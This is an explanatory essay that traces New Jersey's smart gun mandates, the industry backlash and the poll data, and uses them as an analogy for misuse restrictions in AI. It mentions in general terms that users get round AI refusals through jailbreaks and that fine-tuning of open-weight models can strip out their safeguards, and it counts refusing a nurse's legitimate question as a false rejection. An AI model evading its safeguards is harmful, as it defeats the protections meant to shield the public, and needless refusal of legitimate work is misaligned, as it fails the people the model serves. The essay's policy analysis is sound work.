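# Lessons from Smart Gun Mandates for Building Misuse Restrictions into AI Systems

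## What is a smart gun, and why compare it with restrictions on AI?

A smart gun is a firearm that fires only for its owner and people the owner has authorised. In 2002 New Jersey passed a law that would have barred its dealers from selling any other kind of handgun, starting three years after the first smart handgun came on the market. For most of the next two decades, none did. The episode matters to people who work on AI because AI companies and governments are also trying to create built-in use restrictions, which are product features that block some users or some uses without anyone present to enforce the rule.

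Smart guns go by several names. The National Academy of Engineering's *Technological Options for User-Authorized Handguns* (2005) avoided "smart gun" partly because the phrase makes the weapon sound like a person. Greene (2013), in *A Review of Gun Safety Technologies*, a survey for the US Department of Justice, used "personalized firearm", and New Jersey's statute uses "personalized handgun". The gun needs two working parts. One checks who is holding it, and the other physically or electronically blocks it from firing until the check succeeds. The check can use something the person knows (a PIN), carries (a ring with a radio tag inside) or has on their body (a fingerprint). The owner first has to enrol, as with a new phone. A pistol from the Colorado company Biofire, which checks both fingerprint and face, is the first of its kind to reach the market, according to Luke C. (2026), in *Biofire's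 Fire-By-Wire 9mm Smart Gun*.

### The shootings behind the idea

Engineers and legislators wanted smart guns to prevent four kinds of shooting in which the shooter may not be the gun's owner.

Young children find handguns and fire them. The National Academy of Engineering counted 72 children aged 14 or under who died in accidental shootings in the United States in 2001. Many people who kill themselves with a handgun use one that belongs to a relative or friend, and suicides made up 57% of the handgun deaths in the Academy's figures for that year. According to a federal estimate the Academy used, thieves took roughly 300,000 guns a year, slightly more than half of them handguns. A suspect may also take a police officer's gun in a struggle. Of 616 officers killed in the line of duty between 1994 and 2003, 50 were killed with their own guns.

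The police figure had already fallen from about 15 deaths a year in the 1980s to about five. The Academy put this down partly to body armour, better trauma care, training, and holsters that are hard for anyone else to draw from. So police already had cheaper ways to prevent these deaths than an electronic lock.

These numbers are old, and the total has grown. Everytown's *Smart Guns and Gun Safety Features*, a page from a group that campaigns for gun control, reports nearly 46,000 gun deaths a year, including those of more than 4,300 children and teenagers. A smart gun could prevent only some of those deaths, because its lock doesn't stop the owner from firing it.

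### Who may use it, and for what

That last limit arises because a smart gun restricts only *who* may use it. Once the check succeeds, the user can shoot a paper target, a burglar or a spouse.

A restriction on *what* the tool may do lets anyone use it but blocks some uses. People have proposed such restrictions for guns too. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021) proposed having an ethically correct AI guard the gun. Zaid Al-Ali, in Verfassungsblog's *Should Guns Be Able to Say No?* (2026), suggested a "limited-target" firearm with sensors and software that would keep it from firing at plainly unlawful targets, such as children in a school. Al-Ali conceded that the software would sometimes misidentify a target because of height, posture or lighting, but argued that society already tolerates some automated error from self-driving and semi-autonomous vehicles.

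An AI model refuses when it declines a request that its makers have trained or instructed it not to fulfil. Most refusals are restrictions on *what*, because they typically depend on the request and not on the person making it. AI developers can also restrict *who* uses a model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes both safety training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful content, and an arrangement in which the developer serves a dangerous model only to some authenticated groups, such as university virologists. Controls on AI chips combine the two kinds of restriction, because a government may care both about which country's companies have the chips and about what they do with them.

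Smart guns and AI restrictions also differ in whom they restrict. A smart gun's owner normally decides who is authorised to use it, so the lock stops other people, whereas an AI refusal restricts the paying customer. The difference would be smaller if the state helped decide who could be authorised. The National Academy of Engineering raised the possibility that enrolment might need a link to a database of convicted felons, in which case the owner would no longer have full control over who could use the gun.

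### Two kinds of error

Both kinds of restriction can fail by blocking a legitimate user or use (a *false rejection*) or by allowing one they were meant to block (a *false acceptance*).

A phone that unlocks by fingerprint can make two kinds of error. When the owner enrols a finger, the phone stores a mathematical description of it. At each later touch, software computes how similar the new print is to the stored description, and the phone unlocks if the score is above a set threshold. A false rejection occurs when the phone stays locked for its owner, for example because of wet hands, and a false acceptance occurs when it unlocks for a stranger. *A Tale of Two Errors*, an explainer from the US standards agency NIST, suggests that a good setting for a phone might let a random stranger in once in 10,000 tries and shut the owner out once in 100,000. At that rate, an owner who unlocks the phone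 a hundred times a day would be falsely rejected about once every three years.

A single threshold, *t*, sets both rates. The false rejection rate is the share of the owner's attempts that score below *t*, and the false acceptance rate is the share of strangers' attempts that score above it. With a given sensor, raising *t* means accepting fewer strangers but rejecting more of the owner's smudged or hurried touches, and lowering it does the reverse. A better sensor can improve both rates at once by pushing the owner's scores and the strangers' scores further apart.

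The right choice depends on who each error would hurt. For police, the National Academy of Engineering considered false rejections much worse, because an officer whose gun will not fire may die, while a suspect who has just grabbed the gun has little time to keep trying the lock. A police gun should therefore stay able to fire if its battery fails. In a home, a false acceptance may let a child fire the gun, so the Academy treated that rate as very important for homeowners and allowed for a gun that locks when its electronics fail if children live in the house. Its proposed specification tolerated a false acceptance rate of up to 5% and called for a lower false rejection rate, as near zero as possible. Biofire (2025) used more absolute sales language in testimony to a Massachusetts commission, describing its pistol as "always locked for anyone else".

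The same terms fit AI. Refusing to help a nurse with a question about overdoses is a false rejection, and helping a poisoner is a false acceptance. But the thumb on a phone's sensor either is the owner's or isn't, while the same request to an AI system can come from a legitimate user or a malicious one. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask this, but so might a person who wants to alter a virus to escape the immune system and has broken that plan into innocent-looking pieces. A system that looks only at the words has to treat both people alike, so it will be wrong about one of them wherever the threshold is set.

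As a remedy, Wybitul proposes that AI systems also consider who is asking. Ordinary requests would need no check, but only users with a verified affiliation would get answers in fields such as advanced bioengineering. In effect, this would add a smart gun's check on its user to a restriction on use. Wybitul leaves open how the verification would work and how to define the risk categories.

### Three restrictions on AI

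An AI model like those behind chatbots consists mostly of *weights*, a very long list of numbers that a comparatively short program uses to turn a question into an answer. Training sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly on huge amounts of text. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a small amount of new data to change its behaviour. Developers can use it to teach a model to refuse requests, and other people can use it to make the model stop refusing.

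A *hosted model* runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it over the internet without receiving a copy of its weights. Providers restrict misuse partly through training. In a common method, people rate the model's answers, and further training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. Many providers add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it scores as harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges that technical safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts, and users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a refusal. But *Structured access* (2022) points out that users without a local copy have nothing to modify, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that a provider that checks its customers' identities can cut off those who try to break the safeguards. Some providers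 now also restrict who can use a model. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, with extra guardrails, to the public and Mythos 5 only to selected business partners, according to the newsletter writer guillermopower in *YOU CANNOT BAN MATH, SOFTWARE, OR PHYSICS*.

Other controls are in or around the specialised chips that developers use in great numbers to train and run the largest AI models. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in such a chip, its firmware or its supporting software that reports on or limits how someone uses the chip. One example is location verification, which estimates where a chip is, for instance by timing its replies to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds of the request must come from less than about 1,500 kilometres away. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists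 another idea, models that can run only on specific hardware, so that a thief who copied the weights could not easily use them. The buyer has physical possession of the chips, in a data centre that may be on a different continent from the manufacturer, but may still depend on the manufacturer for software.

With *open weights*, the developer publishes the numbers that make up the model, and anyone can download, run and alter it. The developer may have trained the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but the user has a complete copy on a private machine and needs nothing more from the developer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody can recall the model and that users can bypass its safeguards through fine-tuning or jailbreaking. Researchers are looking for training methods that would make a model resist such fine-tuning. The model would then be tamper-resistant in the way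 a good lock is, measured by the effort, money or skill needed to remove its safeguards.

None of the three matches the smart gun exactly. Hosted models differ mainly because the provider, not the user, holds the product. Users do hold open weights, as they would a gun, but the safeguards restrict uses rather than users, and a copy costs almost nothing to make. Chip controls are probably the closest match, because the buyer holds a physical object with a check that depends partly on who the buyer is.

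### An argument by analogy

Reasoning from guns to AI is an argument by analogy. If two products share some features, what happened with one may happen with the other. Such an argument proves nothing by itself. Its strength depends on how relevant the shared features are to the outcome, and one important difference can invalidate it. *Technologies of Violence*, a Texas Law Review article on law and innovation in gun safety, notes that what its findings teach other fields depends on whether guns are relevantly similar.

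Analogies are nevertheless common in writing on AI policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and found that one use of such comparisons is to warn about approaches that failed. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had earlier called for study of failed controls on other technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses. It found cryptography the most promising comparison, which, like AI, consists of algorithms that run on general-purpose hardware. This is a fair objection to comparing AI with guns, and it is strongest for models with open weights.

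Several writers have set guns beside AI all the same. *AI Should Not Be an Open Source Project* (2018) asked whether people should need a licence for a computer as they do for a firearm. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* likened the claim that a ban on dangerous open models would bind only the law-abiding to the old slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. From the opposite camp, Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* argued that AI bans will fail as computing gets cheaper, and pointed to 3D-printed firearms as the precedent. These comparisons concern licences and bans, which govern whether a person may have the thing at all. The smart gun raises a narrower issue, about a product that people may have, with a restriction inside it, and four questions decide how much its history can teach:

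- Does the restriction work? The two error rates are part of the answer, but a lock can perform well in a laboratory and still prevent little harm if most of the harm comes from authorised users.
- Who bears its cost? The buyer of a smart gun pays for the electronics and carries the risk of a false rejection, while much of the benefit goes to other people, such as the victim of a crime that a thief can no longer commit with it.
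- Can someone remove it? New Jersey's definition, as Giffords, a gun-control organisation, sets it out, requires a permanent feature that nobody can deactivate and a gun "reasonably resistant" to unauthorised firing. "Reasonably" leaves open how much time and skill an attacker may have.
- Does a legal duty help or hinder? A mandate can create a market for a product that buyers would not otherwise ask for. It can also turn them against it, and *Technologies of Violence* concludes that New Jersey's requirement provoked such a backlash that it probably slowed the adoption of smart guns.

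## How did New Jersey's mandate work, and why did no smart guns follow?

The New Jersey law that drew this backlash took effect on 23 December 2002, when nobody in the United States was selling a smart handgun. The preamble to the New Jersey Legislature's *CHAPTER 130*, the Childproof Handgun Law, gives the aim as "fostering the development of personalized handguns". It also records that the state had already set aside $1 million for the technology, a fifth of what the federal government allocated in the same year. The rest of the act, the ban on other handguns, was meant to create customers for personalized ones.

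### The 2002 law step by step

To count as a personalized handgun, a gun needed built-in technology that "automatically limits its operational use" and that nobody could readily deactivate, so that it "may only be fired by an authorized or recognized user". Read literally, "only" meant that the gun could never mistakenly accept an unauthorized user. Makers could choose the method, and the act lists radio tags, fingerprints, magnetic encoding and remote control among the possibilities. The attorney general also had to establish, by testing or other reasonable means, that the gun met the reliability standards its maker applied to its ordinary handguns or, if the maker had none, the usual industry standards.

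The ban on other handguns depended on a trigger clause, a provision under which a legal duty begins only when some event occurs. This one required only that a manufacturer deliver one production model to a licensed dealer in New Jersey "or any other state". The gun had to come from a regular manufacturing process that turned out multiple copies, so a prototype did not count, but no customer had to buy one. The attorney general had to report every six months on whether such a gun was available, and a report that it was would start the countdown to the ban.

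Accounts of the law disagree about how long the clock ran. MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide*, a report by the broadcaster NPR from 2014, gives 30 months, and other accounts give three years. The statute sets out three steps:

1. On the first day of the 24th month after the report, the attorney general directs the State Police to draw up a list of approved smart guns.
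2. The State Police have up to six months to prepare the list and make it available to dealers.
3. On the first day of the sixth month after that, the ban begins.

If the attorney general had reported on 1 December 2014 that a smart gun was available, the order to the State Police would have followed on 1 December 2016. The ban would have begun on 1 June 2017 if the police had produced the list that same day, or on 1 December 2017 if they had used their full six months. The delay was therefore 30 to 36 months, and the two figures in circulation are the ends of that range. Because the reports came only twice a year, up to six more months could pass between the gun's delivery and the report.

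After that date, licensed manufacturers and dealers could not sell any handgun in New Jersey, or bring one into the state, unless it was a smart gun or an antique. Knowingly violating this ban was a crime. The ban did not cover rifles, shotguns or handguns that residents already owned, so even if the mandate had worked as planned, the guns in New Jersey homes would have changed slowly.

The act exempted guns for the police, federal officers, the armed forces and competitors in certain sanctioned shooting competitions. The attorney general could extend the rule to state and local police, but only if a seven-member commission found smart guns fit for duty. The commission, made up of a sheriff, a prosecutor, police officers, a firearms instructor and the head of the State Police, would meet at least once a year and give "due regard" to officers' safety. No similar commission decided whether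 the guns were fit for civilians. The act also provided that putting a gun on the list of approved guns did not guarantee its safety, and it barred lawsuits against the state over the list.

### Why others wanted to stop the first sale

The mandate created lopsided incentives. David Kopel, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told NPR in 2014 that nobody would want to sell a smart gun if the sale would impose a handgun ban on New Jersey.

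Suppose a small company can sell 1,000 smart pistols a year nationwide at a profit of $300 each, or $300,000 in total. Suppose also that New Jersey shops sell 50,000 ordinary handguns a year, that manufacturers earn $100 on each, and that the average buyer would pay $50 to keep the freedom to choose an ordinary model. If the ban ends those sales, manufacturers lose $5 million a year and buyers lose something worth $2.5 million to them. Together they would lose 25 times what the company would earn, so they have far more reason to stop the first delivery than the company has to make it. They have the same reason in every state, because a delivery to a shop in California would also start the clock on New Jersey's ban.

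The mandate could also have made the small company money. If 20,000 of those 50,000 buyers settled for the only pistol still on sale, the company would earn $6 million a year in New Jersey alone, which could attract inventors and investors. But that profit was at least two and a half years away, any rival that got a smart gun onto the list would share it, and the company would need a factory twenty times as large to earn it. Meanwhile, it would depend on dealers and gun owners who had good reason to resent it. An established manufacturer was in a worse position. If it had a fifth of New Jersey's ordinary sales, launching a smart gun would put $1 million a year of its own profit at risk, so its best course was to launch nothing and hope that nobody else did either.

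### The attorney general's decision on the Armatix iP1

In 2014 the iP1, a .22-calibre pistol from the German company Armatix, came close to triggering the clause. It worked only near a wristwatch that sent it a radio signal. A shop in California and another in Maryland announced they would stock it, then backed out in response to boycotts and death threats.

The attorney general's office had not been watching for such a gun. According to the Brady Center, a gun-control group, the office's six-monthly reports had stopped in 2003, so the state had skipped about twenty of them. The group's local chapter sued in May 2014 to make the state obey the law, and in late November the attorney general produced a report. According to Courthouse News, the report concluded that the iP1 was not a personalized handgun, because anyone could fire it while it was within ten inches of the watch. The iP1 therefore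 did not start the law's clock. The Brady side dropped its claims and said it was pleased that the state had begun to implement the law.

Bearing Arms' *NOT SO SMART* (2014), an article on a gun-rights site that welcomed the decision, reproduces part of the report. The attorney general's office found that the iP1 failed the definition, so it saw no need to consider whether the gun was reliable. The office read the definition strictly. Under its test, a gun fails if a second person can pull the trigger beside the token. It is hard to see how any gun that unlocks near a radio token could pass, yet the statute names radio tagging first among the acceptable technologies.

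So the ban never came into force, and the State Police never drew up a list. The callers who threatened the two shops in the spring were trying to prevent a ban that the pistol would not have triggered, but they could not have known this before the attorney general's decision in the autumn. The possibility of a ban was enough to deter dealers from stocking the pistol.

### From admission to repeal

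Loretta Weinberg, the Democratic state senator who was the law's main sponsor, conceded to NPR in 2014 that the mandate had become an obstacle to smart guns. "That's the exact opposite of what we really intended to do," she said. She offered to repeal it if the National Rifle Association (NRA) would publicly agree not to obstruct the technology, but she got no reply.

Weinberg, the law's author, then tried to replace it without the NRA. Her bill would have dropped the ban on ordinary handguns and required wholesalers and retailers to carry one smart gun once the attorney general had approved a model. *Proposed N.J. Smart-Gun Mandate* (2015), an article in the NRA magazine America's 1st Freedom, reports that the state Senate passed the bill by 22 votes to 15 in December 2015, and calls it "New, But Not Improved". The New Jersey Legislature's record, *NJ S3249*, shows that the bill failed by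 pocket veto on 19 January 2016, meaning the governor let the session end without acting on it. The old mandate remained law for another three and a half years.

A new governor, Phil Murphy, signed a similar bill in July 2019. According to TheBlaze's *New Jersey's latest gun law could be a big problem*, Murphy said the 2002 law had led gun lobbyists to suppress the technology. In the same article, Scott Bach, the head of the state's rifle and pistol clubs, predicted that "swapping one failed mandate for another" would doom smart guns.

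### The 2019 replacement

*NJ S101* (2019) repealed the ban and created a seven-member Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission. Three members represent the attorney general, the State Police and the health department. The governor appoints a paediatrician, a gun dealer or gun-rights advocate, a campaigner against handgun violence and an expert in radio or biometric identification. The commission sets standards and keeps a roster of approved models. An applicant pays for an independent laboratory or the State Police to test its gun, and the commission votes within 45 days of receiving the results.

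The new law also softened the definition, replacing the requirement that only an authorised user could fire the gun with the phrase "reasonably resistant". The commission could then, in principle, approve a gun like the iP1 if it judged a ten-inch range reasonable.

The law still has a trigger clause, but it now imposes a much smaller duty. Within 60 days of the first gun being added to the roster, every licensed retail dealer must offer at least one approved model, display it conspicuously beside a sign explaining its features, and take orders for any other gun on the roster. A dealer who sells out must reorder within 21 days. The fine is up to $500 for a first offence and up to $1,000 for a second, and a third brings a six-month licence suspension. Legislators removed a provision from an earlier draft that would have let small dealers apply for an exemption. Dealers may keep selling every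 ordinary handgun they sold before.

New Jersey has more than 300 gun shops, according to The Trace, a newsroom that covers gun violence. If each had to buy one smart pistol at $1,500, roughly what Biofire charges, the total would be about $450,000. That would be a minor burden for the shops, but it would not reduce manufacturers' sales or buyers' choices.

The governor announced appointments to the Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission in April 2021, about eight months after the statutory deadline (New Jersey Governor's Office, *Governor Murphy Announces Appointments to Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission*, 2021). The first meeting with minutes took place in January 2022. No member of the public attended the commission's meetings in May and June 2023, according to its *Public Session Meeting Minutes* (2023). The minutes show that in May, Robert Nixon, one of the governor's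 appointees, urged colleagues not to set standards so arduous that the technology could never develop. In June, he also objected to a proposal that applicants should have to prove they could make enough guns. The others agreed to drop the proposal, although the law would give every shop in the state only 60 days to find a smart gun.

The Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission's *Performance Standards and Qualifying Criteria Resolution* (2023) followed on 23 June and set nine requirements. Three came directly from the statute and cover the lock. The gun must not discharge when someone drops or mishandles it, and firing must not deform or wear it. It must also comply with state and federal law, carry no deceptive claims, and come from a licensed manufacturer. Under the ninth, nobody may submit a gun without the consent of its manufacturer or the manufacturer's authorised distributor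 or dealer.

NRA-ILA (2023), the NRA's lobbying arm, mocked the requirement about wear, which no machine could meet if the commission took it literally. More seriously, none of the nine requirements contains a number or sets how often the gun must fire for its owner. The National Academy of Engineering had proposed limits on error rates in 2005, but the commission left such limits to test protocols it had not yet written.

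The ninth requirement, the manufacturer's consent, matters most for the incentives. The statute lets a "manufacturer or other entity" apply, which might have allowed a campaign group to buy a smart gun and submit it. The commission's consent requirement let each manufacturer block such applications for its own guns.

Biofire has used that veto. Kai Kloepfer, its founder and chief executive, told The Trace in 2023 that the company would never apply, because forcing a chore on gun shops would not encourage them to support its product. In *Guest Testimony of Kai Kloepfer* (2025), he repeated the refusal to the Massachusetts commission and added that certification could lead to "political weaponization" of the technology. Biofire opposes any law that requires the use or sale of smart guns, directly or in effect. Kloepfer called a full mandate a de facto gun ban, because a single $1,500 model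 designed for home defence cannot replace thousands of others and no company could supply a whole state. He preferred tax credits, rebates, independent evaluation by state firearms experts and storage laws that explicitly recognise smart guns.

Kloepfer also said that a full mandate would give one small company a monopoly. At the time, that company would have been Biofire, so its opposition to mandates deserves attention. But Biofire also sells to people who distrust gun control, and publicly opposing mandates reassures them, so the testimony was also good marketing.

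In April 2025 the commission's official page, the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission (PHAC)*, still described the commission as "creating a process" for getting a gun onto the roster, and listed no document later than the 2023 standards. In August 2026 Giffords still described the dealers' duty as waiting for a first approved gun. More than seven years after the repeal, the second mandate, like the first, had not yet bound anyone. Biofire alone cannot keep it from taking effect, because every shop would have to stock an approved model if any other manufacturer applied and passed.

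### Did the mandate cause the delay?

Kloepfer told the Massachusetts commission that the 2002 law "froze" the field by antagonising gun owners and scaring off investors. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026) gives this some official support. The board, which decides which handguns dealers may sell in Maryland, has reported on smart guns every year since the early 2000s, but for years it had almost nothing to report. Notable changes came only in the past few years, "roughly corresponding" to the repeal in New Jersey, and the board took this as evidence that mandates had hindered the technology they were meant to promote.

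The board is not an independent source on this point. According to its report, Biofire raised the argument unasked, and the board commissioned no analysis of its own. The board's reports also show when smart guns became available, but the timing fits the argument only loosely. New Jersey repealed the ban in July 2019, and the Maryland Handgun Roster Board (2024) still found no smart gun available to general consumers. By June 2025 the Maryland Handgun Roster Board (2025) counted two, and a year later it counted three: Biofire's pistol, a $995 model from Lodestar that uses a fingerprint, a PIN or Bluetooth, and a pistol from Free State Firearms that unlocks with a radio ring.

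A five-year gap is consistent with investors waiting for the repeal and engineers then needing time, but also with the repeal having had no effect. Kloepfer founded Biofire in 2016, while the old mandate was still law and shortly after the first attempt to replace it had failed, so the law did not deter the company that later attracted the most attention. Its venture capital, over $50 million by 2025, may explain more than the change in New Jersey law. Kloepfer's claim that the law deterred investors is plausible, but he gives no example.

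For much of the period, the technology was not ready. In the late 1990s, before New Jersey's law existed, the Florida company iGun built a shotgun that unlocked with a radio ring. As far as the Maryland Handgun Roster Board knows, iGun never sold it. Around 2014 the board judged that smart guns existed "at least for demonstration purposes". That year, the New Jersey Institute of Technology was building a pistol that recognised its owner's grip, and an official there thought two years might be enough to solve the remaining engineering problems. None of the three smart pistols on sale in 2026 uses grip recognition.

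Sensors have since become cheaper and better, partly because phone makers buy them in enormous numbers. Smart guns are more capable than they were in 2014, but they cost about the same. Mearian (2016), in *German arms maker Armatix to release second smart gun in U.S*, put the price of the iP1 at $1,365, more than twice that of many conventional 9mm pistols. Lodestar now charges less than that for a 9mm gun with a fingerprint reader, but Biofire charges more, and Kloepfer said that its electronics, sensors and optics add hundreds of dollars to the cost.

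By November 2014, the attorney general had decided that the iP1 did not meet the law's definition, so a dealer could have sold it without starting the countdown to New Jersey's mandate. Yet as far as the Maryland board knows, Armatix never sold one in the United States. Probably the hostility outlasted its legal cause, and the gun, which a person with a few magnets could unlock, was also not good enough to sell.

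The mandate alone does not easily explain the behavior of the large manufacturers. Colt, Remington and FN had all said they were working on smart guns, but in July 2026 the Maryland board could find no major manufacturer with public plans to make one, and it did not know why. If fear of a ban in New Jersey had been the main obstacle, some of them should have returned to the work by now. The weaker mandate that remains, which requires each shop to stock one smart pistol, seems a poor reason for companies of that size to stay away.

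The law's effect is hard to isolate because there was only one law, one repeal and three products from three small companies. The trigger clause also covered deliveries in every state, so no part of the country was unaffected and could serve as a comparison. The evidence of harm is strongest for 2014, when the law helped keep one gun out of two shops and its own sponsor said it was backfiring. The law probably delayed smart guns by some years, but it is unlikely to account for the full two decades, since the early designs were weak and the big companies have stayed away even without the ban.

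Weinberg still defended the original idea after the repeal. She told The Trace that the requirement was meant to encourage a market despite the industry's resistance to the technology, and she compared it to the laws that require seat belts and airbags in cars. The continued absence of the large gun makers gives her some support because it suggests they would not have acted on their own. But a seat belt law sets a date that every car maker has to meet. New Jersey's date depended on when a company first delivered a smart gun, so the industry could postpone the duty indefinitely by delivering none. A fixed date would have prevented that, but the state would have had to bet that somebody would have a reliable smart gun ready in time.

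## Why did gun makers, dealers and buyers turn smart guns down?

Gun owners were boycotting companies over smart guns before New Jersey passed its mandate in 2002, so those boycotts must have had another cause. *Technologies of Violence* treats the losses at Colt and Smith & Wesson as part of the backlash against the state's law, but both companies had angered their customers by 2000.

### Colt's failed demonstration

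By the 1990s, Colt, an old and famous gun maker, was facing bankruptcy, and lawsuits threatened profits across the industry (WFAE, 2016). Donald Zilkha, a Manhattan investment banker who did not own a gun, bought the company, planning to revive it with a smart gun. According to *How An Idea To Develop A Safer, Smart Gun Backfired* (Rose, 2016), he expected the police to want one because a suspect could not use it against them, and parents to want one because it would prevent accidents.

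Neither group responded as Zilkha had hoped. Stephen Albanese, who looked after the New York police department's guns for 20 years, said officers' worst nightmare was to pull the trigger and hear a click. Many gun owners objected because they thought that once a smart gun was on sale, the government would soon require all guns to be smart. Some boycotted Colt, and Alan Rice of the New Hampshire Firearms Coalition recalled that they felt betrayed.

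Colt then invited a *Wall Street Journal* reporter to see its prototype, which needed a radio signal from a wristband to fire. The chief executive put on the wristband and pulled the trigger, but the gun did not fire. The story ran on the front page. Colt had spent more than half a million dollars of federal money on the design, and the Justice Department's research arm had planned to buy twenty prototypes for police academies to test. Colt closed the programme in 2000.

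It is hard to measure how much the boycott was to blame, because Colt was already short of money when it began. Customers also had grievances besides smart guns. According to Quartz's *What Obama means when he says the NRA has blocked "smart gun" technology*, Ronald Stewart, Colt's chief executive from 1996 to 1998, wrote a trade-magazine editorial in favour of national registration. The editorial must have looked like confirmation to people who already suspected that smart guns were a step towards gun control.

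### The Smith & Wesson agreement

Smith & Wesson, then the country's largest gun maker, committed to smart guns under pressure from lawsuits. It faced more than 30, many from cities that blamed gun makers for the cost of gun violence, and the federal Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) was threatening another. Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, an account critical of the industry, says chief executive Ed Shultz negotiated in secret at airports. Glock's general counsel joined the talks for a few weeks but left after disagreeing with Shultz about whether smart guns were feasible.

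Smith & Wesson signed the deal on 17 March 2000, and the governments that were party to it agreed to drop their suits. According to HUD's summary of the terms, *Agreement Between Smith & Wesson and the Departments of the Treasury*, the company promised to spend 2% of its annual firearms revenue on smart gun technology and to build the technology into every new model within 36 months, except collectors' guns. If the eight largest manufacturers all agreed, the technology would go into every new gun, including those of existing designs.

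Smart guns were one of many items in Smith & Wesson's 2000 settlement with the government, and many of the others applied to dealers. An authorised dealer could not sell at a gun show unless every sale there followed a background check. A customer who bought several handguns could take one home and had to wait 14 days for the rest. The dealer also had to stop selling large-capacity magazines and semi-automatic assault weapons. The trade journalist Hausman put the number of affected retailers at about 22,000. The NRA claimed that the rules would apply to every gun in the shop, whoever made it. In April the company clarified that they covered only its own products, and Violence Policy Center's *Smith & Wesson "Clarification" of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000), from a gun-control group, called the settlement a sham.

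Sales fell nearly 40% in a year. The British owner, which had paid more than $100 million for Smith & Wesson in 1987, sold it for $15 million, and Shultz lost his job. Nobody enforced the agreement. RealClearPolicy's *Smart Gun Doesn't Exist for Dumb Reasons* (2019) attributes the near-ruin to the decision to invent smart guns, and quotes a company filing from that year: "Sales still suffer from this misstep."

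That account is too simple, because the dealers' code gave shops and customers more immediate reasons for anger than a pistol still three years away. The boycott is good evidence that gun buyers will punish a company for making a deal with a government they distrust. It is much weaker evidence of what they thought of the smart gun itself, which Smith & Wesson never brought to market.

No other manufacturer signed the agreement. Andrew Cuomo, who led HUD, later wrote that talks with the others stopped because they chose to wait for the presidential election, since they would have legal immunity if George W. Bush won. They lost little by waiting, and they could gain the customers who had left Smith & Wesson.

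### Two dealers in 2014

Fourteen years later, shops came under the same pressure, this time partly because of New Jersey's mandate. The Oak Tree Gun Club in California agreed to sell the Armatix iP1, the watch-linked pistol that nearly triggered New Jersey's ban. Gun-rights activists called for a boycott and published personal information about the owner. The club removed every reference to Armatix and denied ever having sold the gun. The Trace (2016) reports that a dealer in Rockville, Maryland, received death threats after deciding to offer it.

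A shop had little to gain by selling the iP1 despite opposition. Suppose it sold twenty a year and made $200 on each. Losing a few dozen regular customers could cancel out that $4,000, and no profit on a pistol would make up for a death threat. A very small number of people can also frighten a dealer. *Technologies of Violence* concedes that a determined minority of buyers is as likely as New Jersey's law to explain the slow progress of smart guns.

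### The government as a customer

Police orders could have created a market even without private buyers. The day after the Smith & Wesson deal, Cuomo and the mayors of Atlanta, Detroit and Miami promised to favour the company when buying police guns. NRA-ILA condemned the promise, saying it distorted procurement. Glock briefly considered signing its own agreement to avoid losing police contracts, but decided against it.

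President Obama returned to the idea in January 2016, when he told the departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense to plan how to get gun safety technology into use and to consider buying smart guns, Security Magazine reports. The Justice Department had awarded more than $12 million in grants for smart guns between 1997 and 2014, but those grants paid only for development. The Belgian company FN received over $2 million, built a 9mm pistol that worked with a radio ring, and stopped when the grants ended in 2006. A large order would have given such a company a reason to continue.

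Some police leaders were receptive to smart guns. The Los Angeles Times' *Access to safer guns is favored by most in U.S., poll finds* (2016) reports that the sheriff of King County in Washington, the San Francisco police chief and the president of the international police chiefs' association all said police should consider them. But ten years later, the only police user mentioned in the Maryland Handgun Roster Board's annual report was the sheriff's office of Real County, Texas, which, according to the manufacturer, uses a smart pistol when transporting prisoners.

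### What buyers told pollsters

Poll results on smart guns vary widely. In 2013 the National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), the gun industry's trade association, found that 14% of Americans were likely to buy one. Just over two years later, academic researchers found 59% willing.

NSSF's *Americans Doubt Reliability of 'Smart Guns'* describes the first poll, for which McKeon & Associates telephoned more than 1,200 people on 7 and 8 October 2013. The pollsters asked how likely people would be to buy a gun with smart gun technology "that prevented it from firing except for specific authorized ...". Some 74% said they would not buy one or were not very likely to. The pollsters also told people that the guns would depend on battery power, and 74% thought the guns would be unreliable.

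In the academic survey, Julia Wolfson of Johns Hopkins and colleagues at Harvard and Northeastern asked a nationally representative web panel of 3,949 people how willing they would be to buy "a childproof gun that fires only for authorized users" if they were to purchase a new handgun. Of the whole sample, 58.8% were willing, 18.2% were unwilling and the rest were undecided. Among gun owners, 42.8% were willing.

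The industry attacked this survey in NSSF's *Smart Guns, Dumb Survey* (2016), which argued that people who answer online polls are unusually comfortable with technology, that the survey used the word "childproof" even though no gun can be, and that it didn't ask about price.

Two other surveys from 2016 help to test these objections. In *Do Americans want to buy 'smart' guns?*, Wallace (2017) asked 261 gun owners and 263 non-owners, again online, "which type of firearm would you purchase?" They could choose a smart gun, a traditional one, "unsure" or "never". Wallace's definition of a smart gun left out the word "childproof", yet about 46% of owners chose the smart gun, slightly more than in Wolfson's survey, so the word probably did not sway gun owners much. The sample was small, though, and not nationally representative.

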